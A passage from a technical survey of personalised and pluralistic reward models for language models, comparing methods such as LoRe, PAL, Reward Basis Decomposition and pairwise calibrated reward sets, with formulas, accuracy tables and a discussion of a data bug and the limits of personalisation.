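where $e(x,y)$ is the frozen embedding. The matrix $V$ has 4,096 rows and $K$ columns, and each column turns the embedding into one base reward. The weights $w_u$ are zero or more and add up to 1, as in PAL. With $K=8$, everybody shares 32,768 numbers and each person adds eight. A million users would need 8 million stored weights, compared with about 4 billion if each had a separate weight for every number in the embedding.

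Training fits $V$ and all the weights together:

$$\min_{V,\{w_u\}}\;\sum_u\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_u}\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(r_u(x,y^+)-r_u(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

For a new person, the developer keeps $V$ fixed and fits only $w_u$. Dividing by $|D_u|$, the number of comparisons person $u$ made, gives every annotator the same influence on the shared basis, instead of more influence to those who made more comparisons. An outsider who wants to know whose judgments counted should therefore look for this term.

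*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also uses a weighted sum of base rewards, and estimates a new user's weights from about ten responses.

### Whose preferences the tests used

The table compares each design with a single reward for everyone, using the accuracies that each method's developers published. Accuracy is the share of unseen choices that the reward predicts correctly.

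| Method and data | Whose choices | One reward for everyone | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning, helpful or honest answers | 2 simulated types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Variational preference learning, four qualities | 4 simulated types | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL, long or short summaries | 2 simulated types | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 2,000 simulated people | 86.4% | 93.8% |
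| LoRe, TL;DR summaries | 40 real workers | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 1,286 real participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The simulated tests suit the methods well. In the first row, one type of user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which both types agreed, so a single reward could hardly do better than guessing. Each simulated user also answered between two and eight questions from a fixed list. The method still beat a single reward when a quarter of those answers were randomly flipped. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

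Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter. With ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method. That gap is impressive, but ten comparisons are plenty for telling two such types apart. PAL was also about two points more accurate than PickScore, a leading single reward model, at predicting which of two generated images real people would choose. PickScore lacks personal weights but also differs from PAL in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the weights helped.

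PersonalLLM suits LoRe even better because it simulates each person as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, with weights that add up to 1, which is the form LoRe assumes.

The most striking remaining result in the table, LoRe's on PRISM, has not held up. In that result, LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per person to learn from, on average, and did as well on people left out of training as on the others.

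### Separating the shared part from the personal part

A personalised reward model can beat the model it started from without learning anything about individuals, simply because it has trained on new data and learned what most people in that data like. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to tell these two kinds of learning apart. They split each person's weights into a population part $\bar w$, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part $\delta_u$:

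$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

Training uses the logistic loss over all comparisons pooled together, so prolific annotators count for more than in LoRe. It adds a penalty on the size of each part:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\|V\bar w\|^2+\lambda_\delta\,\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}\|V\delta_u\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalty on the population part and on the personal parts. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves everyone with the same reward, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much personalisation contributed.

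The weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe. In the running example, weights of −4/3 and −2/3 on the two base rewards put C one point above A and B, which tie. These weights describe the extra annotator who wants only C, which no mixture with positive weights could do.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to 200 people from Community Alignment who had each supplied at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median person supplied 225, since a choice among four answers can yield three pairs. The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model, which predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices without further training. Reward Basis Decomposition raised this by 3.0 percentage points, nearly all of it from the population part. The personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although even a one-point gain would have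 been easy to see.

Removing the penalty on the personal parts made no difference, so the penalty was not suppressing them. Personalisation also did not help the 37 people who had each supplied at least 250 pairs, so too little data per person was not the explanation either.

The next experiment tested the method on new users, for whom personalisation is supposed to be most useful. The shared parts were trained on 140 people and then frozen, and only the personal part was fitted for the other 60.

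| Pairs from each new person | Shared part only | With a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five or ten pairs, the personal part mostly fitted noise. The shared part had never been trained on these people's choices, but on its own it still beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on them. In another check, with 941 annotators, a shared reward trained on half of them predicted the other half's choices to within 0.2 points of a reward trained on that other half. Much of what the model learned from these annotators was evidently common to all of them.

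On the same data, LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the original reward model. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, which means it had memorised its training data.

### A formatting error

Before making this comparison, Eldagla and colleagues had to correct a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A reward model could therefore pick the chosen answer by its punctuation. After the fix, accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the original reward model's.

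Eldagla and colleagues report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the bug affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect on each figure is unclear, since the published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%. In any case, the figure is no longer good evidence that four comparisons are enough to learn a person's taste.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

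A result of zero could mean that there was nothing to find or that the method could not detect it. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in data and tried to recover them. They first invented 60 people with different preferences, such as liking confident answers or disliking formatting, and had them judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. For 37% of the pairs of answers, at least two of them made opposite choices. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each person's own reward predicted 91%. On the real data, by contrast, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than a stranger's did.

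The second control used real PRISM embeddings. It removed any preference the data already showed along a chosen direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, then planted a new preference along that direction, with half of the people preferring one way and half the other. Before planting, accuracy was 0.54. With a planted signal half as large as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings, accuracy rose to 0.83, using 15 pairs per person. So PRISM has enough data to recover a preference of that strength.

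That is a very strong preference, though. If the differences between answers were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total. The planted signal was about 32 times that size, and the only other strength reported was eight times larger still. The control shows that the method can find a strong signal that divides people into two opposite camps, but not how weak a signal it can detect.

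Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no useful personal preferences with this data and this embedding, not that people have none. The embedding may matter a lot, because Skywork is a single-score reward model and its training may have removed features on which people's opinions cancel out. A person's taste may also depend on the subject. Someone might like blunt replies about code and gentle ones about grief, and one fixed direction per person would average these preferences into almost nothing.

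The sample also matters, because keeping only the English comparisons left out two thirds of Community Alignment and probably most of the cultural differences its designers had hoped to capture. PRISM has people from many more countries but far less data on each, and the personal parts gave no reliable gain there either. The follow-up study of PRISM's participants two years later had also found little benefit in adapting models to individual ratings.

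This is consistent with the evidence that annotators disagree. People can disagree often even when a few dozen comparisons aren't enough to predict how. Asking annotators the same questions again would show how much of their disagreement could be learned.

Fitting the model to 200 people takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor once the embeddings are ready, and Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on graphics processors for the whole project. A developer could run this check before paying for a personalised system.

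### Gains reported in 2026

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, report better results by taking into account how little a system knows about each user. Their encoder turns each of a person's comparisons into a normal distribution, then combines the distributions so that the more certain ones count for more. The result, $q_u$, gets narrower as comparisons accumulate. Each base reward has a distribution of its own, $p_k$, and a person's weight on it depends on how close the two are:

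$$w_{u,k}\;\propto\;\exp\big(-W(q_u,p_k)^2/T\big)$$

The distance $W$ depends on both the centres and the widths of the distributions, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest distribution.

The method also makes less confident predictions when a person's base rewards conflict. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the score gaps that the base rewards give a pair, and $s^2$ their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

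$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+0.39\,s^2}}\right)$$

If the gap is +4 under one base reward and −2 under another, and the two are weighted equally, the usual formula gives a probability of 73% and this one gives 62%.

Lee and colleagues reran the earlier methods for comparison, with a small language model as the starting point for all of them.

| Data | One reward for everyone | LoRe | Variational reward factorisation |
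|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated people | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, real workers | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM, real participants | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

LoRe now only matches a single reward on PRISM, as expected if the bug had inflated its original result. The new method gains 4.9 points on simulated people but only about two on real people. The gains on real people are larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are probably not noise, but they may not all come from personalisation. When Lee and colleagues replaced the cautious formula with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the single reward, so the cautious formula alone might account for much of the advantage. Measuring accuracy with the same weights for every user, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would show how much the personal weights add.

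The method takes little compute to run for new users. Once the language model has processed a person's comparisons, estimating their weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by repeated adjustment. For a million users, this step takes about ten minutes instead of a day or more.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on what individual users had asked for. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that user wants the answer to cover. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the list and one that avoided it, and a good personalised reward model should prefer the first. The questions and past interactions come from an existing dataset of user histories, but no user chose between the two answers, so the preferences are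 inferred.

The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, achieved by Gemini-3-Flash itself. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models struggle with personalisation, but the models received no information about the user in the main comparison, so it is more surprising that they did so much better than guessing. One reason may be that the answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. Ma and colleagues also suggest that many personal wishes overlap with what most people want.

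Among the reward models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned for the test, variational preference learning beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by six to ten points in two of the areas and was one point behind in the third. PAL did no better than guessing. The test had only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several comparisons. This makes it a poor test of how well those methods learn about a person.

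In their experiments with user histories, adding a user's past questions directly to the input made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a short list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. The form in which a reward model receives information about a person may therefore matter more than the information itself.

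### From personal rewards to personal answers

Even an accurate personal reward is useful only if it changes the answers, and training a language model for every user would be unaffordable. With base rewards, $K$ language models are enough in principle. The best policy for base reward $b_k$ is $\pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{b_k/\beta}$. If a person's weights add up to 1, multiplying these policies together gives the best policy for that person:

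$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_{u,k}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the running example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, each group gets its favourite answer 99% of the time. Someone with equal weights on the two base rewards gets B 92% of the time. A real language model writes one token at a time, so combining models this way is only approximate.

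It is harder to establish whether people would like the results. Bose and colleagues point out that participants in an existing dataset can't judge newly written answers, and that the language models researchers use as judges tend to favour majority tastes. Most evidence on personal rewards therefore comes from predicting choices people had already made.

### The case for personal rewards, and its limits

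In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop merging preferences altogether. A reward model trained on everyone's choices serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the 40% are served worse every time, and people in the minority on several such preferences are served much worse. Gârbacea claims that personalisation would help these people without making the majority worse off.

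This holds only if the system identifies each person's group correctly. In the running example, giving everyone B already gives the 45 people their favourite. A personalised chatbot would give them A, which they rank last, whenever it mistook them for members of the larger group. The average would still improve as long as the chatbot misidentified fewer than 38% of people, but any mistake about the 45 would leave them worse off. Personal rewards that are barely more accurate than a shared one therefore carry a risk that simulated tests don't show, because simulated users are easy to recognise.

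Gârbacea answers the objection that personalisation costs too much by arguing that small add-ons to a shared model make it affordable, and that existing software can serve thousands of them from one graphics processor. Gârbacea also replies to the objection that people's preferences are unstable, arguing that some, such as a preferred style of communication, are steadier than others, and that systems should learn to tell them apart. The null result on Community Alignment is a reason to test that claim on real users before relying on it.

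The more serious objection is that personalisation can narrow what people see. Someone whose chatbot gives A 99% of the time rarely sees B, so they have little chance to discover that they like it, and the system collects almost no evidence that their preferences have changed. Gârbacea acknowledges this danger, along with the risk that a system could exploit a person's weak points to manipulate them, or infer their health or politics from seemingly harmless preferences. But a single reward can narrow opinion too. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

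Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation. Systems could freely adapt tone, length, format and technical level. On sensitive topics and with vulnerable people, they could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection from harm to others would be the same for everyone. Systems would also have to show people a range of views.

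Such a bound need not lower the value much. If the chatbot in the running example had to give each group the other's favourite 10% of the time, the value would fall from 1 to 0.95 for the larger group and to 0.9 for the smaller one. The average would be 0.93, still well above the 0.725 that the best shared policy achieves.

Designers can also build some limits into the reward. In LoRe, each person's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards, with no negative weights. If every base reward scores a dangerous answer below a refusal, so does every possible user's reward, and an auditor has to check only the $K$ base rewards instead of a million personal ones. Reward Basis Decomposition lacks this guarantee because it allows negative weights, which can reverse the ranking of the two answers.

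Users would find it harder to check their own weights. Many different choices of $V$ and weights in Reward Basis Decomposition give identical predictions, so a single column of $V$ has no meaning by itself, and users could not dispute a statement such as "your weight on component 4 is 0.3". Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared reward as a whole with eleven named qualities and found weak links with seven, including confidence and helpfulness. However, the direction for repetition reversed when a different language model wrote the example texts that defined each quality.

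The bounds have to apply to everyone, including people who disagree about which topics are sensitive or which claims are harmful. Gârbacea suggests setting them through open deliberation that people can challenge. The developer of a personalised chatbot would need to make fewer shared decisions about style, but would still need a rule for aggregating people's views on the most contested questions.

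## Matching vote shares with a small set of reward functions

Learning a reward for each person takes several comparisons per person, and the developer has to know who made them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with anonymous votes. The developer trains a small set of reward functions, each with its own ranking of the answers, and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the functions that rank one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that answer. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function.

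### Two functions for 100 annotators

A set of $k$ functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, predicts this vote share for $y$ over $y'$:

$$\hat p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big]$$

The term $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if function $j$ scores $y$ higher and 0 otherwise, so the size of the score gap doesn't matter. The calibration error is the squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares, averaged over pairs of answers that the starting model writes.

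In the running example, two functions match every vote share. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.55. The other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.45.

| Prediction | A over B | B over C | A over C | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single ranking (A, B, C) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |
| An even split for every pair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.085 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 37% | 82% | 73% | 0.032 |
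| Two weighted functions | 55% | 100% | 55% | 0 |

The split also holds under strong optimisation. Here each reward function gives its group's utilities, and the starting model and penalty ($\beta=0.1$) are the same as for personal rewards. The first policy nearly always gives A and the second nearly always gives B. Picking one of the two at random, according to their weights, gives A 55% of the time, B 45% and C less than 1%, whereas a single reward with the same penalty gave B 99.5% of the time. A developer can therefore keep both sides of a disagreement while almost never giving the answer that nobody ranks first.

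These three vote shares fit only one mix of rankings, but most sets of vote shares fit several. If every pair of answers splits 50–50, half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population ranks B top, but half the people in the second do. A set of reward functions calibrated to one population is also calibrated to the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't distinguish such populations.

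The same ambiguity applies across prompts. If people split evenly on a question about religion and on one about taxes, a set of two functions could match both splits while pairing the religious answer with either view on taxes. Its members therefore can't be assumed to represent real groups. Like soft labels, the set also can't distinguish groups with firm opposing views from people who are nearly indifferent.

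### Why a few functions are enough

Suppose a developer picks $k$ annotators at random and turns each one's complete preferences into a reward function with weight $1/k$. As in an opinion poll, the squared difference between the share among these $k$ people and the true share $p$ would average $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one set of $k$ functions must therefore have a calibration error of $1/(4k)$ or less. Seven functions are enough for a typical error of 19 percentage points, 25 for 10 points, and 100 for 5 points, regardless of the number of annotators, prompts and answers.

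This argument proves that a good set exists, but a developer can't use it to build one, because nobody knows an annotator's preferences on every possible answer. For a single prompt with $m$ answers, $m(m-1)/2+1$ functions are always enough for a perfect set, which is 46 for ten answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, even when the vote shares are known, no algorithm can always find a perfect set in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

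Matching vote shares exactly is difficult because some lists of shares can't come from consistent rankings. If 80% of people preferred A to B, 80% preferred B to C, and 80% preferred C to A, the shares would add up to 240%. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the sum can't exceed 200%. A fast method for finding sets of reward functions that match exactly would also detect every impossible list, and so would quickly solve the classic hard problem of ordering items with as few contradictions as possible. This result applies only to exact matching and doesn't rule out fast methods that come close.

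A further theorem shows that, with enough training pairs, the set's error on them will be close to its error on new pairs from the same source, judged by the same population. The number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions, which is a reason to keep the set small. The bound is too loose to use. For four functions that each compute a weighted sum of 4,096 features, it takes about 6 billion pairs to guarantee that the two errors differ by less than 0.1.

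### Removing extreme members

A calibrated set could include a function that most people would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by its disagreement score, the chance that it and a random annotator prefer different answers in a random pair. They count a function as an outlier if its score exceeds $b$ times the lowest achievable score plus $(b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the set's calibration error and the developer chooses $b$. They prove that outliers make up at most $1/(b-1)$ of the total weight, and that a set without them has an error of at most

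$$\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{b-1}\Big)^2$$

With $b=11$ and a perfectly calibrated set, the developer removes at most 10% of the weight and the error stays below about 0.01. But if the set starts with an error of 0.01, the outlier threshold is above 1.2. Disagreement scores cannot exceed 1, so the theorem then allows any function.

The removal procedure in the proof can also discard functions that are not outliers, because it removes the functions furthest from the set's average until it has used up the permitted weight. In the running example with $b=3$, it is allowed to discard up to half of the weight, and it deletes the function that represents the 45 people. That function's disagreement score is 0.37, far below the outlier threshold of 0.9 and not much above the other function's 0.30.

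A larger $b$ protects the 45 people but not smaller minorities. With $b=11$, an 8% minority that consistently disagrees with everyone else can lose its function while the error on the pairs they disagree about rises by only 0.006. A view's distance from the mainstream doesn't show whether it is dangerous or just unpopular, so a developer worried about dangerous answers should test directly whether each function rewards them.

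### Training on what the set gets wrong

Searching for all the functions and weights at once would take too much computing. Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time instead:

1. Take a language model already fine-tuned on example answers, replace its output layer with one that gives a single score, and train it on the vote shares (soft labels).
2. For each pair, subtract the share that the current set predicts from the actual share. The difference is called the residual.
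3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on the residuals, so that it concentrates on the pairs the set gets most wrong.
4. Add the new function to the set, refit all the weights, and go back to step 2. Stop at a chosen number of functions, or when the error on held-out pairs no longer falls.

None of these steps uses annotators' names, their demographic groups or the clusters that MaxMin-RLHF infers. The procedure does need vote shares, which are its only evidence of disagreement. With one vote per pair, the developer could hardly measure how well the set of reward functions matches them. On a pair that splits 55–45, a set that reproduces the split exactly still has an expected squared error of 0.25 against a single vote, compared with 0.06 against the average of four.

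Adding functions one at a time can also produce a poor set. In the running example, the best first function is a compromise that ranks the answers B, A, C. It gives A too little support against B and too much against C. To correct both errors, the next function must rank A above B and C above A, which gives the order C, A, B. (This assumes that each pair enters training in both orders and each answer can take any score.) With the best weights, two thirds and one third, the calibration error falls from 0.168 to 0.057. But drawing a function at random according to these weights would select C a third of the time, although all 100 annotators prefer B to C. A lower error doesn't guarantee that every function represents a view somebody holds.

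### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward functions, starting from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with more than one judgment per pair. They measured calibration error on held-out prompts and compared it with a floor, the lowest error any single ranking function could achieve. The table gives an estimate of that floor, based on the average size of the majority, and compares it with predicting 50–50 for every pair.

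| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Floor for one function | Predicting 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% | at least 0.14 | 0.12 below the floor |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% | at least 0.07 | 0.01 below |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | at least 0.06 | 0.01 above |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% | at least 0.03 | 0.09 above |

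On all four datasets, sets of two to four functions had lower error than the floor, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, this is a weak result. A single ranking can predict only vote shares of 0% or 100%, so a constant guess of 50% beats it whenever the average majority is below 75%. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would make that guess for every pair without learning anything. The result on TL;DR is more impressive, because a constant guess fails there and the single function used for the floor always picks the answer that won the test votes.

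A fairer baseline would be a single reward model trained on vote shares, with the gaps between its scores read as predicted shares. In the running example, this model has an error of 0.032, compared with 0.135 for the best single ranking. Halpern and colleagues consider only rankings because a policy trained with a weak KL penalty depends on the ranking and not on the size of the gaps. But with a stronger penalty, a single policy can also preserve a split vote, so the experiments leave open how much several reward functions improve on one model trained well on soft labels.

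The functions in each set differed. Each function ranked 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on PersonalLLM and from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Random error in training would also lower these correlations, so the developer should retrain the set and check whether similar functions result.

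The top-ranked answers show the differences more clearly. For a question about the most difficult sport, one function ranked first an answer that listed ice skating, alpine skiing and BASE jumping, and another ranked first an answer that listed ice hockey, baseball and chess. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top answers from five functions were all cautious and differed mainly in emphasis. One model had written all the available answers, which limited how much the functions' selections could differ. The researchers used this selection as a stand-in for training policies, so the experiments don't show how several trained policies would behave.

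### Four ways to use several policies

Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users an answer from each policy, letting them choose a policy, drawing a policy at random according to its weight, or merging the answers into a joint statement. The table compares these options for the running example, in which one policy always gives A and the other always gives B.

| Use | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Average | Generated per request |
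|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show both answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | one answer per policy |
| Let the user choose a policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | one answer |
| Draw a policy at random | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.63 | one answer |
| Write a joint statement | depends on the text | depends on the text | depends on the text | one answer per policy, then the statement |

All four require training and storing every policy. Together, six models with 8 billion parameters each take up about 100 gigabytes at the usual precision, although small add-ons to a shared model would need much less.

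Showing users every answer preserves the most variation, but it gives them more to read, and they can't see how common each view is unless the developer displays the weights. Near-duplicate functions can also overrepresent a view. On MultiPref, three of the eight functions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with one another, so what may be a single point of view would fill three places in the list.

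Letting users choose a policy takes less computation per request, but the functions come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one favours. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, avoid this problem by starting from named rewards, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Their algorithm looks for a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting of these rewards. It lays a grid over the weightings, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be close enough to optimal, and then removes redundant policies. They point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the policy those weights produce, so choosing from finished examples is easier.

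If the named rewards were the two groups' utilities in the running example and there were no KL penalty, a menu of two policies, "always A" and "always B", would cover every weighting. As with MaxMin-RLHF, group sizes make no difference, so the menu protects rare tastes but does not show how common they are.

A random draw keeps views in the right proportions across many users, but each user often gets an answer meant for somebody else. In the running example, a random draw has an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.725 for giving everyone B. Brodkey and colleagues describe a simpler case with two equally common types of user, who each value a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Drawing every user's answer from the same mix is worth 0.5 on average, whatever the mix, while giving each type its preferred answer is worth 1. Random draws suit stories and images best, because people usually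 complain that a model's output there is too uniform. For advice, a developer could draw once per conversation so that a user who repeats a question doesn't get the opposite answer.

A joint statement preserves variation only as far as its text describes it. The model that writes the statement also serves as the aggregation rule, which outsiders can't check as they could a list of weights. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views on highly contested subjects.

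### When the total is right and both groups are wrong

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and sorts their aims into three kinds. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people support. Steerable pluralism means following a particular view, or a particular group's views, when asked to. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a given population would. Showing several answers serves the first aim, letting users choose a policy serves the second, and drawing at random serves the third.

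A model can match the overall vote shares without matching those of each group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose between two options, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the first option. A model that gives the first option 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall 50% split, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

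A pairwise calibrated set can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer has one policy that gives the first option 80% of the time and another that gives it 20% of the time, and assigns each to the wrong group. The pooled vote shares still match exactly. Drawing a policy at random would avoid the reversal, but both groups would then get the first option half the time, 30 percentage points away from their own vote shares.

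A claim of steerable pluralism therefore requires data on the people whose view the model is supposed to follow. Wu and Bodhwani measure how far the model is from those people before and after it receives the instruction. If the model in the example chooses each option half the time when no group is specified, its distance from the group grows from 30 points to 60 after the instruction, a strong response in the wrong direction.

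For Overton pluralism, the evidence is a list of views that real people hold or find defensible. Coverage is the fraction of those views that the model presents, and validity is the fraction of the views it presents that are on the list. In the running example, if only A and B are on the list, a model that presents A, B and C has full coverage but a validity of two thirds. Neither measure depends on how many people hold each view.

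Distributional pluralism requires matching how often people choose each answer and checking that no view is missing. If people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the model is off by only 10 percentage points of probability, but it has lost the view of one person in ten.

Wu and Bodhwani classify pairwise calibration as distributional, with the whole population as its reference. The experiments support this only for the reward functions, because nobody trained the policies. The experiments provide no evidence that a policy would represent a particular group or that the set of reward functions covers every view people hold.

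A developer could still train on anonymous votes and check for group errors on a smaller test set with identified annotators, such as the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged. That test set needs enough people in each group. If 20 of 25 people in a group prefer an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the group's vote share runs from about 61% to 91%. A sample of this size is enough to detect the reversal in the example, but not to distinguish an accurate model from one that is off by 10 points.

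## Reward models whose parts can be read

The reward functions in a pairwise calibrated set have no labels describing what each one rewards. Other designs build the reward from parts that people are meant to understand. An outsider could then see what the model rewards, and a developer could adapt it to a new user by giving some parts more weight and others less.

### Experts and a router

A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring heads, known as experts, and a router that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

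$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k(x,y)$ is the score from expert $k$, and $\alpha_k(x)$ is the weight the router gives that expert. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The personal rewards built from shared base rewards use a similar formula, but their weights depend on the person instead of the prompt.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained such experts on top of a frozen open reward model with 3 billion parameters. For each comparison, the loss averages the experts' separate predictions:

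$$\ell=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

A model trained with this loss can represent a disagreement. In the running example, two experts with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 could firmly rank the answers A, B, C and B, C, A, respectively. Their average prediction would match all three vote shares. But the reward averages the experts' scores, so each answer still gets one number. If the scores were proportional to the two groups' utilities, B would win, as it does with the standard method.

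With this loss alone, the experts turn out much alike. The router gave them nearly equal weights on every prompt, and their score gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. Wang, Mu and colleagues therefore added three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}+\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{H(\alpha(x))}{\log K}\right]-\lambda_2\,\frac{H(\bar\alpha)}{\log K}+\lambda_3\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2$$

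$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the comparisons. $H$ is the entropy of a set of weights, which is 0 when one expert has all the weight and $\log K$ when all experts have equal weight. The first added term, for sparsity, pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt. The second rewards the router for balancing its use of the experts across a batch of prompts, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the weights over the batch. Without this term, the sparsity term led the router to send every prompt to the same expert. The third term penalises correlation between the experts' score gaps, $\Delta_k=r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)$, so that the experts learn different things.

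The sparsity term can discourage the model from representing disagreement. Splitting the running example's prompt 55–45 between two experts lowers the average of $\ell$ by 0.11 compared with using one. With five experts and $\lambda_1=0.5$, as in the first experiment, the split also adds 0.21 to the sparsity penalty. The training loss would therefore be lower with one expert, which can only learn the Bradley–Terry compromise.

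### Are the parts coherent?

The first experiment used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs Reddit comments replying to the same post and counts the one with more reader votes as preferred. Wang, Mu and colleagues grouped the forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained five experts without category labels. They then labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that belong to its category.

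| Reward model | Accuracy | Purity | Experts' advantage in their own category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 70.7% | – | – |
| Experts, ordinary loss | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| Experts, three added terms | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Since 41% of the test pairs are academic, a router that did not use the prompt would have a purity of about 41%. With the added terms, the router clearly separated the categories. It gave one expert 97% of the weight for a question about electrons and another expert 88% of the weight for a question about garlic. But the result is sensitive to the settings, as doubling the strength of the balance term lowered purity from 86% to 67% in single runs.

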